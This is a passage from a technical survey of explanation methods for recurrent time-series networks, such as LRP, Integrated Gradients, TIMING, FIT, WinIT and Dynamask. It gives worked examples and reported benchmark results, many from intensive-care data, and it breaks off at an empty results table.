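Two features of the arithmetic tests favour the all-to-signal rule, which gives the gate no relevance. First, Arras and colleagues removed the separate marker that showed which numbers to add in the original adding problem, because nobody knows how much relevance a marker should get. But a marker, like the moneybag, affects how the network uses other inputs, and a gate can carry that kind of information. Second, the networks had only one memory entry. With more entries, the rule did worse, which Arras and colleagues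 take as a sign that the gates may have stored some of the numbers' values.

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, tested LRP without deleting words. They joined sentences from different newsgroup posts and checked whether the highest-scoring word came from a post on the predicted topic. They also had networks predict whether the next verb in a sentence was singular or plural, and checked whether the highest-scoring word was the verb's subject. They treated gates as fixed weights in LRP and in DeepLIFT, described below, which amounts to the all-to-signal rule.

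| Method | Topic: LSTM | Topic: GRU | Subject: LSTM | Subject: GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 79% | 82% | 86% | 90% |
| DeepLIFT | 78% | 82% | 85% | 91% |
| Gradient × input | 59% | 79% | 73% | 81% |
| Random word | 22% | 20% | 27% | 27% |

LRP outperformed gradient × input by a large margin on the LSTM and by a smaller one on the GRU. On a convolutional network with ReLU activations, both methods scored 89% in the topic test, as expected, because they are nearly equivalent there.

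Other researchers found that LRP did worse than gradient-based methods on an LSTM. Arras and colleagues discount that result because the study passed relevance through the gates using ordinary gradients, which did not conserve total relevance. For a product such as 0.8 × 0.5, gradient × input assigns the full 0.4 to each factor, which doubles the total.

### Contextual decomposition and DeepLIFT

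Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch and colleagues introduced in 2018, splits the LSTM's computation going forwards. The analyst picks a stretch of the series, such as hours 10 to 15, and the method divides the final hidden state into two parts:

h(T) = β(T) + γ(T),

where β(T) comes from the chosen stretch and γ(T) from everything else. With output weights v, the stretch's score is v·β(T). This suits events that last several hours, because the method scores the stretch as a whole. A score for every time step takes T separate runs.

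The split requires replacing the activation functions with linear approximations. Arras and colleagues suspect that the approximations become inaccurate when gates saturate, which may explain the poor subtraction result. An earlier method by Murdoch and Szlam tracks how much of each step's memory survives the later forget gates. Poerner and colleagues advise against it because it misses information that travels by other routes.

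DeepLIFT is closer to LRP, but it divides the difference between the output for the actual series and the output for a baseline series. If ā_i is the baseline value of input i and z̄_j the baseline value of unit j, the rule is

R_i = Σ_j [(a_i − ā_i) w_ij / (z_j − z̄_j)] · R_j.

The bias cancels because it appears in both z_j and z̄_j, which matters for measurements such as body temperature. Suppose a unit subtracts 37 from body temperature, so that its value at 38 °C is 1. If the unit's relevance is 1, LRP's epsilon rule assigns 38 to the temperature and −37 to the bias. If the analyst instead subtracts 37 from the data beforehand, the unit's value is the same, but the rule assigns 1 to the temperature. DeepLIFT with a baseline of 37 °C assigns 1 to the temperature in both cases.

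The epsilon rule also gives zero relevance to any input cell whose value is zero. In standardised data, an exactly average heart rate therefore never receives relevance, even if that normal reading led the network to predict a lower risk. DeepLIFT has the same limitation for inputs at their baseline value, but the analyst chooses that baseline explicitly. DeepLIFT was not designed to handle multiplication, so it still needs a separate rule for an LSTM's gates.

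### Relevance through GRU updates

Two papers from 2026 apply the all-to-signal rule to the GRUs inside temporal graph networks, which process a stream of events between pairs of nodes, such as people or accounts. Each node has its own memory, which the network updates, typically with a GRU, whenever the node takes part in an event.

*Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the relevance of each entry of the new state in proportion to its two terms, (1 − z(t)) ⊙ h(t−1) from the old state and z(t) ⊙ m(t) from the candidate. It then divides the candidate's share between the new input and the old state. Neither the update gate z(t) nor the reset gate receives any relevance.

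In their worked example, one entry has an old value of 0.3, an update gate of 0.549 and a candidate of 0.080. The new value is 0.451 × 0.3 + 0.549 × 0.080, or 0.135 + 0.044 = 0.179. The old state therefore receives 75% of the relevance directly and the candidate receives 25%. A fifth of the candidate's share goes back to the old state along the path through the reset gate, which brings the old state to 80% and leaves 20% for the new input.

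The paper's formula for the reset route conserves relevance if the GRU applies the reset gate to the old state before multiplying by the matrix U_m. The paper's own GRU equations apply the gate after the multiplication, and total relevance is then generally not conserved. The problem doesn't appear in the worked example because its matrix is diagonal, which makes the two versions identical. Anyone implementing the formula therefore needs to know which version their GRU uses.

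Liu and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets by keeping only the events it selected and comparing the new prediction with the original. On every dataset, the new prediction was closer to the original than those from four earlier methods. All four treat the final memories as given, so the result supports tracing relevance through memory but doesn't test the gate rule. The method also selects events by minimising an estimate of one of the two distances used to score it. On two datasets, tracing further back improved the results at first and then made them worse.

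In *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) simulated an epidemic among 500 people, with 20 contacts per time step. The neural network predicted who was infected with 81.6% accuracy, close to the best possible of about 84%. In one example, tracing relevance through the network's memories ranked every contact in the most probable infection chain among the top 20. Methods that ignored the memory updates found at most the last few links in the chain.

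### Measured series and frequencies

Most of the validation of LRP on LSTMs comes from text, but researchers have applied it to other kinds of sequence. *XNAP* (Weinzierl, Zilker et al., 2020) uses the all-to-signal rule on an LSTM that predicts the next step in a business process. For example, an explanation might link a predicted refusal of a bank loan to an earlier request for more details. DeepLight (Thomas et al., 2019) applies LRP to a network that combines convolutions with an LSTM and takes brain scans as input.

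Not every application called LRP uses these rules. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025), which estimates how much longer equipment will last, ignores the gates. It divides each LSTM unit's relevance among the input features in proportion to the absolute size of their weights. A feature's share of a unit's relevance therefore doesn't depend on its value, so a feature at zero can receive as much relevance as one at an extreme.

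Even a correct map over time can be hard to read if the network responds to a rhythm. A daily cycle in heart rate extends over all 48 hours, so its relevance may be thin everywhere. Vielhaben and colleagues address this by placing a Fourier layer in front of the trained network. For each variable, this layer builds the series from waves of different frequencies:

x(t) = Σ_k c_k cos(2πkt/T + φ_k),

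where c_k is the strength of wave k and φ_k its phase. The layer reproduces the original series exactly, so the network's output doesn't change and nobody has to retrain it. Because the layer is a weighted sum, the relevance R(t) of each measurement divides among the waves in the usual way:

R_k = Σ_t [c_k cos(2πkt/T + φ_k) / x(t)] · R(t).

If a reading of 1.0 consists of 0.7 from the daily cycle and 0.3 from faster waves, a relevance of 0.5 divides into 0.35 and 0.15. Adding up these shares over the whole stay shows how much the daily cycle mattered, but not when. Using short windows instead of the whole series recovers some of the timing. Readings near zero are again a problem, because large waves of opposite sign may cancel there and receive very large shares of the relevance.

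## Integrated Gradients and the choice of baseline

Relevance propagation needs a rule for dividing credit at each gate, and different rules produce different maps. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients (IG), which needs no such rule because it uses only ordinary gradients of the whole network. IG averages these gradients along a path from a baseline series to the actual series. The map therefore depends on the baseline, and a multivariate time series has no obvious one.

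### The formula, with a product worked by hand

Let F be the network's output, x the actual table and x′ the baseline table. The score of an input cell is

IG(i,t) = (x(i,t) − x′(i,t)) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x(i,t) dα.

As α rises from 0 to 1, all cells move together in a straight line from their baseline values to their actual values. The integral is the average gradient along this path. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property known as *completeness*.

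Suppose a drug given at hour 5 determines how much a later fall in blood pressure counts in a network's output. The input d is 1 if the patient received the drug, p is the size of the fall at hour 30, and the output is d × p. For a patient with d = 1 and p = 2, the output is 2. With a baseline of zero for both inputs, the path is d = α and p = 2α. The gradient with respect to d is p, which averages 1 along the path, so the drug scores 1 × 1 = 1. The gradient with respect to p is d, which averages 0.5, so the fall scores 2 × 0.5 = 1. The scores add up to 2, as they should. IG therefore credits the drug, which the all-to-signal rule can fail to do.

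If the baseline patient also received the drug (d′ = 1, p′ = 0), the drug scores 0 and the fall in pressure scores 2. Both maps are complete, but the second shows what the fall added, given the drug.

IG also handles saturation. In the earlier example, one piece of evidence supplied 2.5 of a memory entry of 3.0. Gradient × input attributes only about 0.02 to that evidence, while IG with a baseline that lacks the evidence attributes tanh(3.0) − tanh(0.5), or 0.53.

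Two networks that compute the same function always get the same IG scores, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call *implementation invariance*. They show that relevance propagation and DeepLIFT lack this property. Other paths from baseline to input also give complete and invariant scores, but the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally.

Software replaces the integral with an average over m points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system because it was highly nonlinear. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with F(x) − F(x′) and adding points if they differ. This comparison tests the numerical approximation but not whether the scores credit the right inputs, since a method that assigned the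 whole difference to the first hour's heart rate would also pass.

IG also doesn't prevent fading, because its gradients still pass through the forget gates. If the gates erase a measurement at every point on the path from baseline to input, that measurement scores close to zero. In the 2021 rerun of Ismail and colleagues' benchmark, IG performed well above randomly assigned scores on the TCN but still below them on the LSTM.

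### What a baseline means for a series

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image for an object classifier. Hospital data have no clear equivalent. After standardisation, a table of zeros represents a patient whose every reading stays exactly average for 48 hours, and no such patient exists. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* raises the same concern about using a physical system's mean state, which may never occur when there are many variables. It also notes that an explicit baseline has the advantage of making the analyst state the question being asked.

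The differences are easy to see in a linear model. Suppose the risk score rises by 0.02 for each beat per minute of heart rate in the last hour. The patient's heart rate is 110, up from 105 an hour earlier, and the training average is 80.

| Baseline | Baseline heart rate | Score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero in raw units | 0 | 2.2 | difference from a stopped heart |
| Training mean (zero after standardisation) | 80 | 0.6 | difference from an average reading |
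| Last value carried forward | 105 | 0.1 | effect of the last hour's change |
| Sampled training patients | varies | 0.6 on average | difference from other patients |

The mean baseline and the sampled patient baselines give the same result here only because the model is linear. An LSTM is nonlinear, so its average output over many patients generally differs from its output for the average patient.

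Using the last value carried forward as the baseline keeps the series realistic, but it hides persistent conditions. If blood pressure has been dangerously low and steady for 20 hours, every reading equals its baseline and scores zero, except the one where the pressure first dropped. This baseline is therefore much better for explaining what changed than for explaining why the risk is high.

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Delta-XAI*, measured how unrealistic such replacement values make intensive-care data. They replaced cells with zeros, averages or carried-forward values, then scored the altered series by a generative model's error, where a higher score means further from real data. Zeros scored 0.840, averages 0.222 and carried-forward values 0.093. The researchers made this comparison to choose values for deletion tests, but the same concern applies to IG baselines.

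Sampling baselines avoids relying on one artificial patient. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* ran IG with a baseline of zeros and with one of random noise that had the training data's mean and variance. This noise has realistic values but lacks realistic temporal patterns. Real recordings have both, but the analyst has to average the attributions from several of them, each computed along its own integration path.

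*Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) points out that a typical healthy beat, used as the baseline for a heartbeat recording, is difficult to align with the recording in time. If the baseline's peaks come slightly early, x − x′ is large around every peak even when the two beats have the same shape.

*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that fixed replacements such as flat lines or noise often dominate the explanation. Its method, which is not a form of IG, scores whole regions of a signal and uses a second network to generate realistic replacements, so the explanation depends on that network's quality.

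### Two faults in the straight path

*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) identifies two problems with using IG and a zero baseline on time series. First, every point on the path is the original series multiplied by α, so all values shrink together and the series keeps its rises and rhythms. IG therefore never tests how the network responds when the relationship between values at different times is disrupted. Second, the shrunken series may be off-distribution, in which case their gradients may not reflect how the network treats real patients.

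A small example shows the first problem. Suppose a network detects a drop between two readings, a at hour 29 and b at hour 30, by computing ReLU(a − b). For a = 3 and b = 1, the output is 2. Along the IG path, the readings are 3α and α, so the drop persists and the gradients stay at 1 and −1. IG therefore gives 3 to a and −1 to b.

If only a shrinks to zero and b stays at 1, the drop vanishes when 3α falls below 1. The gradient is therefore 1 for two thirds of the path and 0 for the rest. The score of a becomes 3 × 2/3 = 2, which is how much the output falls when a alone goes to zero.

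### How TIMING works

Jang and colleagues' method, TIMING, shrinks some cells and keeps the others at their true values:

1. At one point α on the path, it draws n random segments, each a run of consecutive time steps in one variable. The default is 50 segments of 10 to 48 steps.
2. It keeps those segments at their true values and multiplies every other cell by α.
3. It computes the gradient and discards it for the cells it kept.
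4. It moves to the next α and draws new segments.
5. For each cell, it averages the gradients from the points where that cell was shrunk and multiplies the average by the cell's value.

If the mask M is 1 for cells that shrink and 0 for cells that stay, the score is

TIMING(i,t) = x(i,t) · ∫₀¹ E[ ∂F(α(M ⊙ x) + (1 − M) ⊙ x)/∂x(i,t) | M(i,t) = 1 ] dα,

where E is the average over random masks. Computing this directly would take a full IG run for every mask. Jang and colleagues prove that the averaging and the integration can be done in either order, so one fresh mask per path point is enough for an estimate. The cost is then close to that of ordinary IG: 0.04 seconds per patient on their intensive-care data.

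The default settings treat time steps unevenly. Under the published algorithm, a mid-stay reading in a table of 48 hours and 32 variables shrinks at only about 27% of the path points, while a reading in the first or last hour shrinks at about 84%. This is because segments keep the readings they cover at their true values, and fewer segments reach the ends. With 50 path points, a mid-stay score would use roughly 13 gradients and a final-hour score 42. The number of segments also has to suit the size of the table. In a single-variable series of 152 steps, 50 segments would keep nearly all readings at their true values, leaving almost none to test.

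TIMING keeps implementation invariance and *sensitivity*. Sensitivity means that if the input and baseline differ in one cell and the outputs differ, that cell gets a non-zero score. TIMING loses completeness, however. In the example of the drop, suppose that b is equally likely to shrink or stay whenever a shrinks. The score of a is then the average of 3 and 2, or 2.5, while b still scores −1. The scores add up to 1.5, although the output changed by 2.

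Jang and colleagues state that TIMING's scores need not add up to the change in output, so the abstract's claim that the method maintains IG's theoretical properties is too strong. An analyst can no longer read the scores as shares of the predicted risk, or use their sum to check whether the path has enough points.

### What the segments add

Jang and colleagues tested TIMING on two synthetic datasets and six real ones. Three of the real datasets have many variables: 22,988 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III (48 hours, 32 variables), wearable motion sensors (600 steps, 17 variables) and simulated boilers (36 steps, 20 variables). The other three, which cover brain recordings, semiconductor production and freezers, have one variable each.

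The main network was a single-layer GRU with 200 hidden units. The MIMIC-III experiments also included explanations of a convolutional network and a transformer, but the study did not test an LSTM or a dilated causal TCN.

Their ablation on the GRU compares segments with *RandIG*, which decides independently for each cell whether to shrink it. The score is the sum of the changes in the output as the 50 top-ranked cells are removed one by one, so higher is better. Each column uses a different replacement for removed cells.

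| Method | Replaced by average | Replaced by zero |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.172 | 0.342 |
| RandIG, 30% of cells shrink | 0.175 | 0.350 |
| RandIG, 50% | 0.175 | 0.353 |
| RandIG, 70% | 0.174 | 0.354 |
| TIMING | 0.177 | 0.366 |

With zero replacement, keeping random single cells accounts for about half of the gain over IG, and keeping whole segments accounts for the rest. The share of cells that shrink doesn't explain the difference, since TIMING's default of roughly 40% lies within the range tested for RandIG. Segment length seems to matter, since the score with 50 segments of exactly 10 steps was 0.355, hardly better than RandIG.

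These gains are small. The standard errors, 0.011 in the first column and about 0.021 in the second, are larger than most of the differences. However, they reflect variation across five data splits, which probably affects all the methods alike. On the convolutional network, TIMING had a much larger advantage over IG, scoring 1.173 against 0.925. Across the six real datasets with zero replacement, TIMING's advantage over IG ranged from 1% on the freezers to 110% on the boilers.

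It is also unclear whether TIMING solves the off-distribution problem. A series in which blood pressure suddenly shrinks towards zero at hour 12 and jumps back at hour 25 is not realistic either. The better removal scores are only indirect evidence that the network handles such series more sensibly than uniformly shrunken ones. On Switch-Feature, a synthetic dataset with a known signal, TIMING was only slightly more precise than IG (0.926 versus 0.918).

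Plain IG is already a strong method. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied it with 50 path points to three networks, including the recurrent StageNet, on three clinical tasks. IG beat random scores in all nine combinations of network and task, and DeepLIFT in eight.

In *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared TIMING with IG on forecasts, after tuning TIMING's settings in its favour. TIMING did clearly better on one of three datasets (0.660 against 0.567), and the two methods were nearly level on the others. The forecaster was neither recurrent nor a TCN.

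### Paths through the patient's own past

Another way to handle unrealistic points on the path is to give them less weight, but *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) shows that weighting the path generally breaks completeness. Kim and colleagues' method, SWING, changes the path instead. It explains why a prediction changed between two times, for example why the risk of deterioration rose between 2 and 3 o'clock.

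The network sees a sliding window of recent hours. SWING's baseline for each window is the patient's own window one step earlier, and the path runs through the real windows in between instead of cutting straight across. With two windows X₁ and X₂ there are two baselines, B₁ and B₂. SWING computes the scores from each baseline to each window, subtracts those for X₁ from those for X₂, and averages over the baselines. For either baseline B, the total is

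[F(X₂) − F(B)] − [F(X₁) − F(B)] = F(X₂) − F(X₁).

The baseline's output cancels, so the scores add up to the change in the prediction. SWING therefore keeps completeness, which TIMING gives up.

On an LSTM that predicts deterioration in MIMIC-III, removing SWING's top-ranked cells changed the output by a total of 23.9 thousandths, compared with 15.0 for TIMING and 13.4 for IG. The results over longer gaps are less clear. For changes over 24 hours, a version of SWING without the past baseline or the path through real windows did better than the full method when Kim and colleagues removed the top cells (45.8 against 41.1), but much worse when they removed the bottom cells, which should hardly affect the output (104.1 against 60.3).

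*AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result on a two-layer GRU that monitors simulated data-centre temperatures. The team masked up to eight top-ranked cells in each of 50 cases and measured how much of the change in the prediction disappeared. IG with a zero baseline scored 0.024 and SWING scored −0.015, so masking SWING's top cells made the change slightly larger on average. SWING took 59 milliseconds per explanation, compared with 13 for IG. The test used one trained network and the team's own version of SWING, which they had not checked against the original code.

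The replacement values may explain part of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues replaced removed cells with the last value carried forward, which is close to SWING's baseline, and SWING scored better than IG. Rajkumar and colleagues replaced them with zero, which is IG's baseline, and IG scored better than SWING.

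## Measuring importance by replacing or masking observations

Occlusion replaces one input cell and records the change in the output. Unlike Integrated Gradients, it does not need a path of intermediate series. Because it uses only the network's outputs, it works the same way on an LSTM, a GRU or a TCN and needs no rule for gates. Scoring every cell in the hospital table takes 816 extra runs of the network.

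Neighbouring measurements make these scores hard to interpret. Suppose a patient's heart rate is 120 at hours 29, 30 and 31, and the analyst replaces only the middle reading with the average of 80. The network still receives the fast rate from the hours on either side, so the score may be too low. But the sudden dip to 80 might itself look like an event and change the output, which would make the score too high.

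Replacing many cells at once helps with the first of these errors. *TimeREISE* (Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed, 2022) multiplies the series by random masks that set different stretches of different variables to zero. A cell's score is the classifier's average confidence over the masks that left the cell visible. The number of runs depends on the number of masks, not directly on the size of the table. The paper applies the method to InceptionTime, a convolutional classifier. Setting values to zero can still produce off-distribution inputs.

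### Two models that agree on all real data

A replacement can break a relationship that always holds in real data. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* illustrates this with one variable measured at two steps, x₁ and x₂, and three simple forecasting models:

- f₁ = βx₂
- f₂ = βx₂ + γx₁
- f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁)

For f₁ and f₂, the data follow x₂ = δx₁ plus random noise. The first value, x₁, affects f₁ only through x₂, while f₂ also uses x₁ directly. For f₃, x₂ equals δx₁ exactly, so the bracketed term is always zero. On every real series, f₃ therefore gives the same forecast as f₁, even though the formula for f₃ includes x₁ and the one for f₁ does not.

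By the preprint's standard, x₁ should score zero under f₁ and f₃ and above zero under f₂. The table gives the scores of the 11 methods tested, including FIT, WinIT and Dynamask, which this section explains below.

| Method | f₁ (should be 0) | f₂ (should be above 0) | f₃ (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients, Temporal Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
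| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT, WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The saliency scores imply that γ and δ were both 0.5. With these values, a series in the data might have x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, which makes the bracket in f₃ zero. Replacing x₁ with 0 makes the bracket 1 and raises the forecast by 0.5, but the series (0, 1) never occurs there.

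FIT, WinIT and Dynamask avoid this error, and the preprint recommends them as the best starting point for better methods. This recommendation is generous, because a method that always returned zero would pass two of the three tests. FIT and WinIT missed the direct effect in f₂. Dynamask passed with a score of 0.01, but TS-MULE failed under f₁ with the same score. The experiment also conflicts with the preprint's theorem, which implies that SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, gives x₁ a non-zero score under a model like f₁. In the experiment, KernelSHAP gave it a score of 0.00.

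It is also debatable whether x₁ should score zero under f₃, because the formula contains x₁ and the forecast changes if x₁ changes alone. If a sensor drifts so that x₂ no longer follows x₁, f₁ and f₃ will disagree, and an engineer would want to know this in advance. Replacements that fit the rest of the series are suited to finding which inputs matter on data like the training data. Independent replacements are better for finding what the network would do if one input changed by itself.

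Under the preprint's standard, an input is a direct influence only if it still matters once all the others are known. This is also a problem in the data for f₃, where each value determines the other. By this standard x₂ has no direct influence either, so no input is left to explain the forecast. In practice, systolic and mean blood pressure nearly determine each other.

These examples are two-input formulas, not trained networks. They prove that such errors can happen but don't show how common the errors are in an LSTM or a TCN.

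### FIT: explaining a change in the prediction

*What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) introduces Feature Importance in Time (FIT), a method for explaining networks that update their prediction at every step. Unlike occlusion, FIT keeps the measurement it is scoring and replaces the others at the same step with draws from a *generator*, a second network that has learned how the measurements usually develop.

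FIT uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), which measures how poorly the distribution Q approximates P. Let p(t) be the network's predicted distribution after step t, and p(t | i) its prediction when it receives everything up to step t−1 but only variable i at step t. The score is

FIT(i,t) = KL(p(t) ‖ p(t−1)) − KL(p(t) ‖ p(t | i)).

The first term is how far the prediction moved at step t. The second is how much of that movement remains unexplained when only variable i is known. The procedure is:

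1. Train the generator to predict the distribution of the next row of measurements from the past.
2. Run the network with and without the row at step t to get p(t) and p(t−1).
3. Keep x(i,t) and draw the other variables at step t from the generator, given the past and x(i,t).
4. Average the network's predictions over several draws to get p(t | i), then compute the score.

Suppose the predicted risk of death rises from 0.30 to 0.80 at hour 30. If the new heart rate alone would have raised it to 0.70, heart rate scores 0.534 − 0.026 = 0.508. If the new glucose reading alone would have raised it to 0.35, glucose scores 0.534 − 0.426 = 0.108.

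Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT on recurrent networks trained on three kinds of synthetic data. In *Spike*, the label switches to 1 at the first spike in one of three variables. In *State*, a hidden state determines whether the label depends on the second or the third variable. The correct map marks only the relevant variable, and only at the times the state changes. *Switch-Feature* is a harder version of *State* with three states and smoother series.

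The main measure was the area under the precision–recall curve. On State, FIT scored 0.171 and the next best method, Integrated Gradients, scored 0.041. On Switch-Feature, FIT scored 0.159 and the next best was augmented occlusion, which draws each replacement from the variable's observed values, at 0.048. The generator seems essential to this result, since replacing it with the last value carried forward or with the mean lowered FIT's score from 0.15 to 0.03.

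The results on two clinical tasks from MIMIC-III were mixed. The researchers removed each patient's 50 top-ranked measurements and recorded the fall in the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a GRU that predicted death, removing FIT's choices caused the largest fall, 0.133, compared with 0.095 for occlusion with random values and 0.056 for Integrated Gradients. For a two-layer LSTM that predicted treatments such as ventilation, the fall was 0.050 for FIT, 0.068 for Integrated Gradients and 0.058 for occlusion. These tests included only patients whose predictions changed a great deal, which suits FIT because it is designed to explain changes.

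### WinIT: delayed effects

FIT scores a measurement only by its effect on the prediction at the same step. If a drop in blood pressure at hour 10 leads the network to raise its risk estimate at hour 12, FIT does not count that effect. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with WinIT, which tracks each measurement's effect over a window of later predictions.

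Let E(a,b) be the change in the prediction at step b when generated values replace one variable from step a through step b. The importance of that variable at step a for the prediction at step b is

E(a,b) − E(a+1,b).

When a = b, it is E(b,b). In the example, if replacing blood pressure from hour 10 to hour 12 changes the prediction by 0.6, and replacing only hours 11 and 12 changes it by 0.1, hour 10 scores 0.5. This subtraction deals with the problem of neighbouring readings, since the model can't infer the value at hour 10 from later readings that the generator has also replaced. For one variable and one prediction, the scores within the window add up to the effect of replacing the whole window. WinIT then averages each measurement's importance over the predictions in its window.

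Leung and colleagues repeated the Spike test with a one-layer GRU and added *Delayed Spike*, where the label changes two steps after the spike. The table compares their scores, again areas under the precision–recall curve, with those of Tonekaboni and colleagues.

| Method | Spike (2020 paper) | Spike (2021 paper) | Delayed Spike (2021 paper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinIT | – | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| FIT | 0.866 | 0.803 | 0.002 |
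| Augmented occlusion | 0.932 | 0.944 | 0.005 |
| Occlusion with uniform random values | 0.894 | 0.187 | 0.005 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.520 | 0.887 | 0.883 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.671 | 0.378 | 0.421 |
| Dynamask | – | 0.503 | 0.502 |

A delay of two steps makes FIT and both forms of occlusion useless but does not affect the gradient-based methods. WinIT needs a window of at least three steps to catch the spike, and its score rose sharply as the window grew to that length.

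The two Spike columns also differ. DeepLIFT did much worse than FIT in 2020 but better in 2021, and the score for occlusion with random values fell from 0.894 to 0.187. The 0.187 score varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.332, so one paper's results are a weak basis for ranking these methods.

On MIMIC-III, again with a GRU that predicted death, Leung and colleagues removed the 50 top-ranked measurements and all later values of the same variables. Performance fell by 0.099 for WinIT, 0.082 for Dynamask, 0.073 for FIT and 0.020 for Integrated Gradients. This test disadvantages methods that mark late measurements, because it then removes fewer values. WinIT still came first under two other removal rules, but the order of the gradient-based methods relative to FIT and occlusion changed. Results were similar for an LSTM and a convolutional network.

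WinIT's generator predicts the missing variable from the past alone, while the network still receives the true current values of all the other variables, so the prediction can conflict with them. For example, if mean blood pressure has just fallen, the generator may still supply a normal systolic pressure. FIT's generator avoids this weakness by conditioning its draws on the measurement that FIT keeps.

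Both methods favor observations that the generator fails to predict. A good generator, like a baseline that carries the last value forward, predicts that persistently low blood pressure will stay low, so a long-standing condition can score close to zero. Tonekaboni and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that gradual trends call for a generator that covers several steps. WinIT uses such a generator.

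### Dynamask: fitting a mask to each series

FIT and WinIT score one variable at a time. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) introduces Dynamask, which instead looks for a small set of input cells that together preserve the prediction. For each series, Dynamask fits a mask value m(i,t) between 0 and 1 for every cell. A value of 1 leaves the cell unchanged, and lower values blur it towards nearby readings of the same variable.

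One version of the blur replaces x(i,t) with m(i,t) · x(i,t) + (1 − m(i,t)) · μ(i,t), where μ(i,t) is the average over a surrounding window. If three successive readings are 2, 8 and 2, their average is 4. A mask value of 0.25 then changes the middle reading to 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5. The mask M minimises

error(M) + λ_a ‖sort(M) − r_a‖² + λ_c Σ |m(i,t+1) − m(i,t)|.

The error compares the network's output for the blurred and the original series. The second term sorts the mask values and compares them with r_a, a list in which a share a of the entries are ones and the rest zeros. It therefore pushes the mask to select that share of the cells outright. The third term penalises jumps from one step to the next. Fitting works as follows:

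1. Set every mask value to 0.5.
2. Blur the series according to the mask, run the network and compute the three terms.
3. Adjust the mask by gradient descent, typically for 1,000 rounds, while raising λ_a so that the values move towards 0 or 1.
4. Repeat for several values of a and keep the smallest selection with an acceptable error.

On the State data, Crabbé and van der Schaar explained a GRU with 200 units. They changed the correct answer so that one variable counted as important at every step, not just when the state changed. Dynamask marked 32% of the cells, close to the correct share of one third, whereas Integrated Gradients marked 87%. The set-up accounts for part of this difference. The search covered only values of a from 0.15 to 0.35, so the mask could hardly have marked far too many cells.

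The answer treated as correct is also doubtful. The network has to infer the hidden state from the measurements. The averages of the second and third variables both shift by 2.0 between the states, more than twice their standard deviation, so both help to identify the state. A faithful map might therefore mark both variables at a step where that answer marks only one.

Rebuilding this test from the papers may also produce a much easier one. The printed probabilities give a 90% chance of the second state at every step, whatever the current state, so a map that always marked the third variable would be right about 90% of the time. The original State data probably had longer-lasting states, since Integrated Gradients ranked its cells slightly better than chance but reached an area under the precision–recall curve of only 0.041. Under the printed probabilities, random scores would reach about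 0.06 on the same task.

On MIMIC-III, replacing the cells that Dynamask selected changed a GRU's predictions of death more than replacing the cells that any other method selected. However, Dynamask, unlike the other methods, had been optimised for almost exactly what this test measured. The researchers had fitted its masks to maximise the change in the prediction when a window average replaced the selected cells, with a window wide enough to cover the whole stay. The test replaced the cells with the average over the stay.

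Blurring can also hide persistent conditions. A reading that is constant throughout a patient's stay equals its own average, so blurring leaves it unchanged and provides no basis for the mask to mark it as important.

### Learned replacement values

Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, objects that a local blur is the wrong replacement for series with long-range patterns. In a series with regular spikes, blurring one spike creates an unusual gap, and the network may react to the gap. A better replacement would be another ordinary spike. His method, Extrmask, therefore learns the replacement values along with the mask. If G(x) is the table of replacements, which a bidirectional GRU computes from the whole series, the network receives

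m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ G(x),

and training minimises

λ₁‖m‖₁ + λ₂‖G(x)‖₁ + error,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The first term keeps the mask small. Without the second term, G could simply copy x, and an empty mask would reproduce the prediction perfectly.

That second term pulls the replacements towards zero, so it again matters what zero means in the data. G also takes the entire series as input, including the cells that the mask selects, so it could in principle fill the cells it replaces with a few strong values that lead the network to the same prediction. The mask would then miss the true evidence. Only the penalty on the size of G(x) discourages this.

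Enguehard tested Extrmask on a one-layer GRU with State data modelled on Crabbé and van der Schaar's. Both papers rescale each map to the range 0 to 1, then average precision and recall over all cut-offs. In the table, the 2021 results come from Crabbé and van der Schaar and the 2023 results from Enguehard.

| Method | Precision, 2021 | Recall, 2021 | Precision, 2023 | Recall, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
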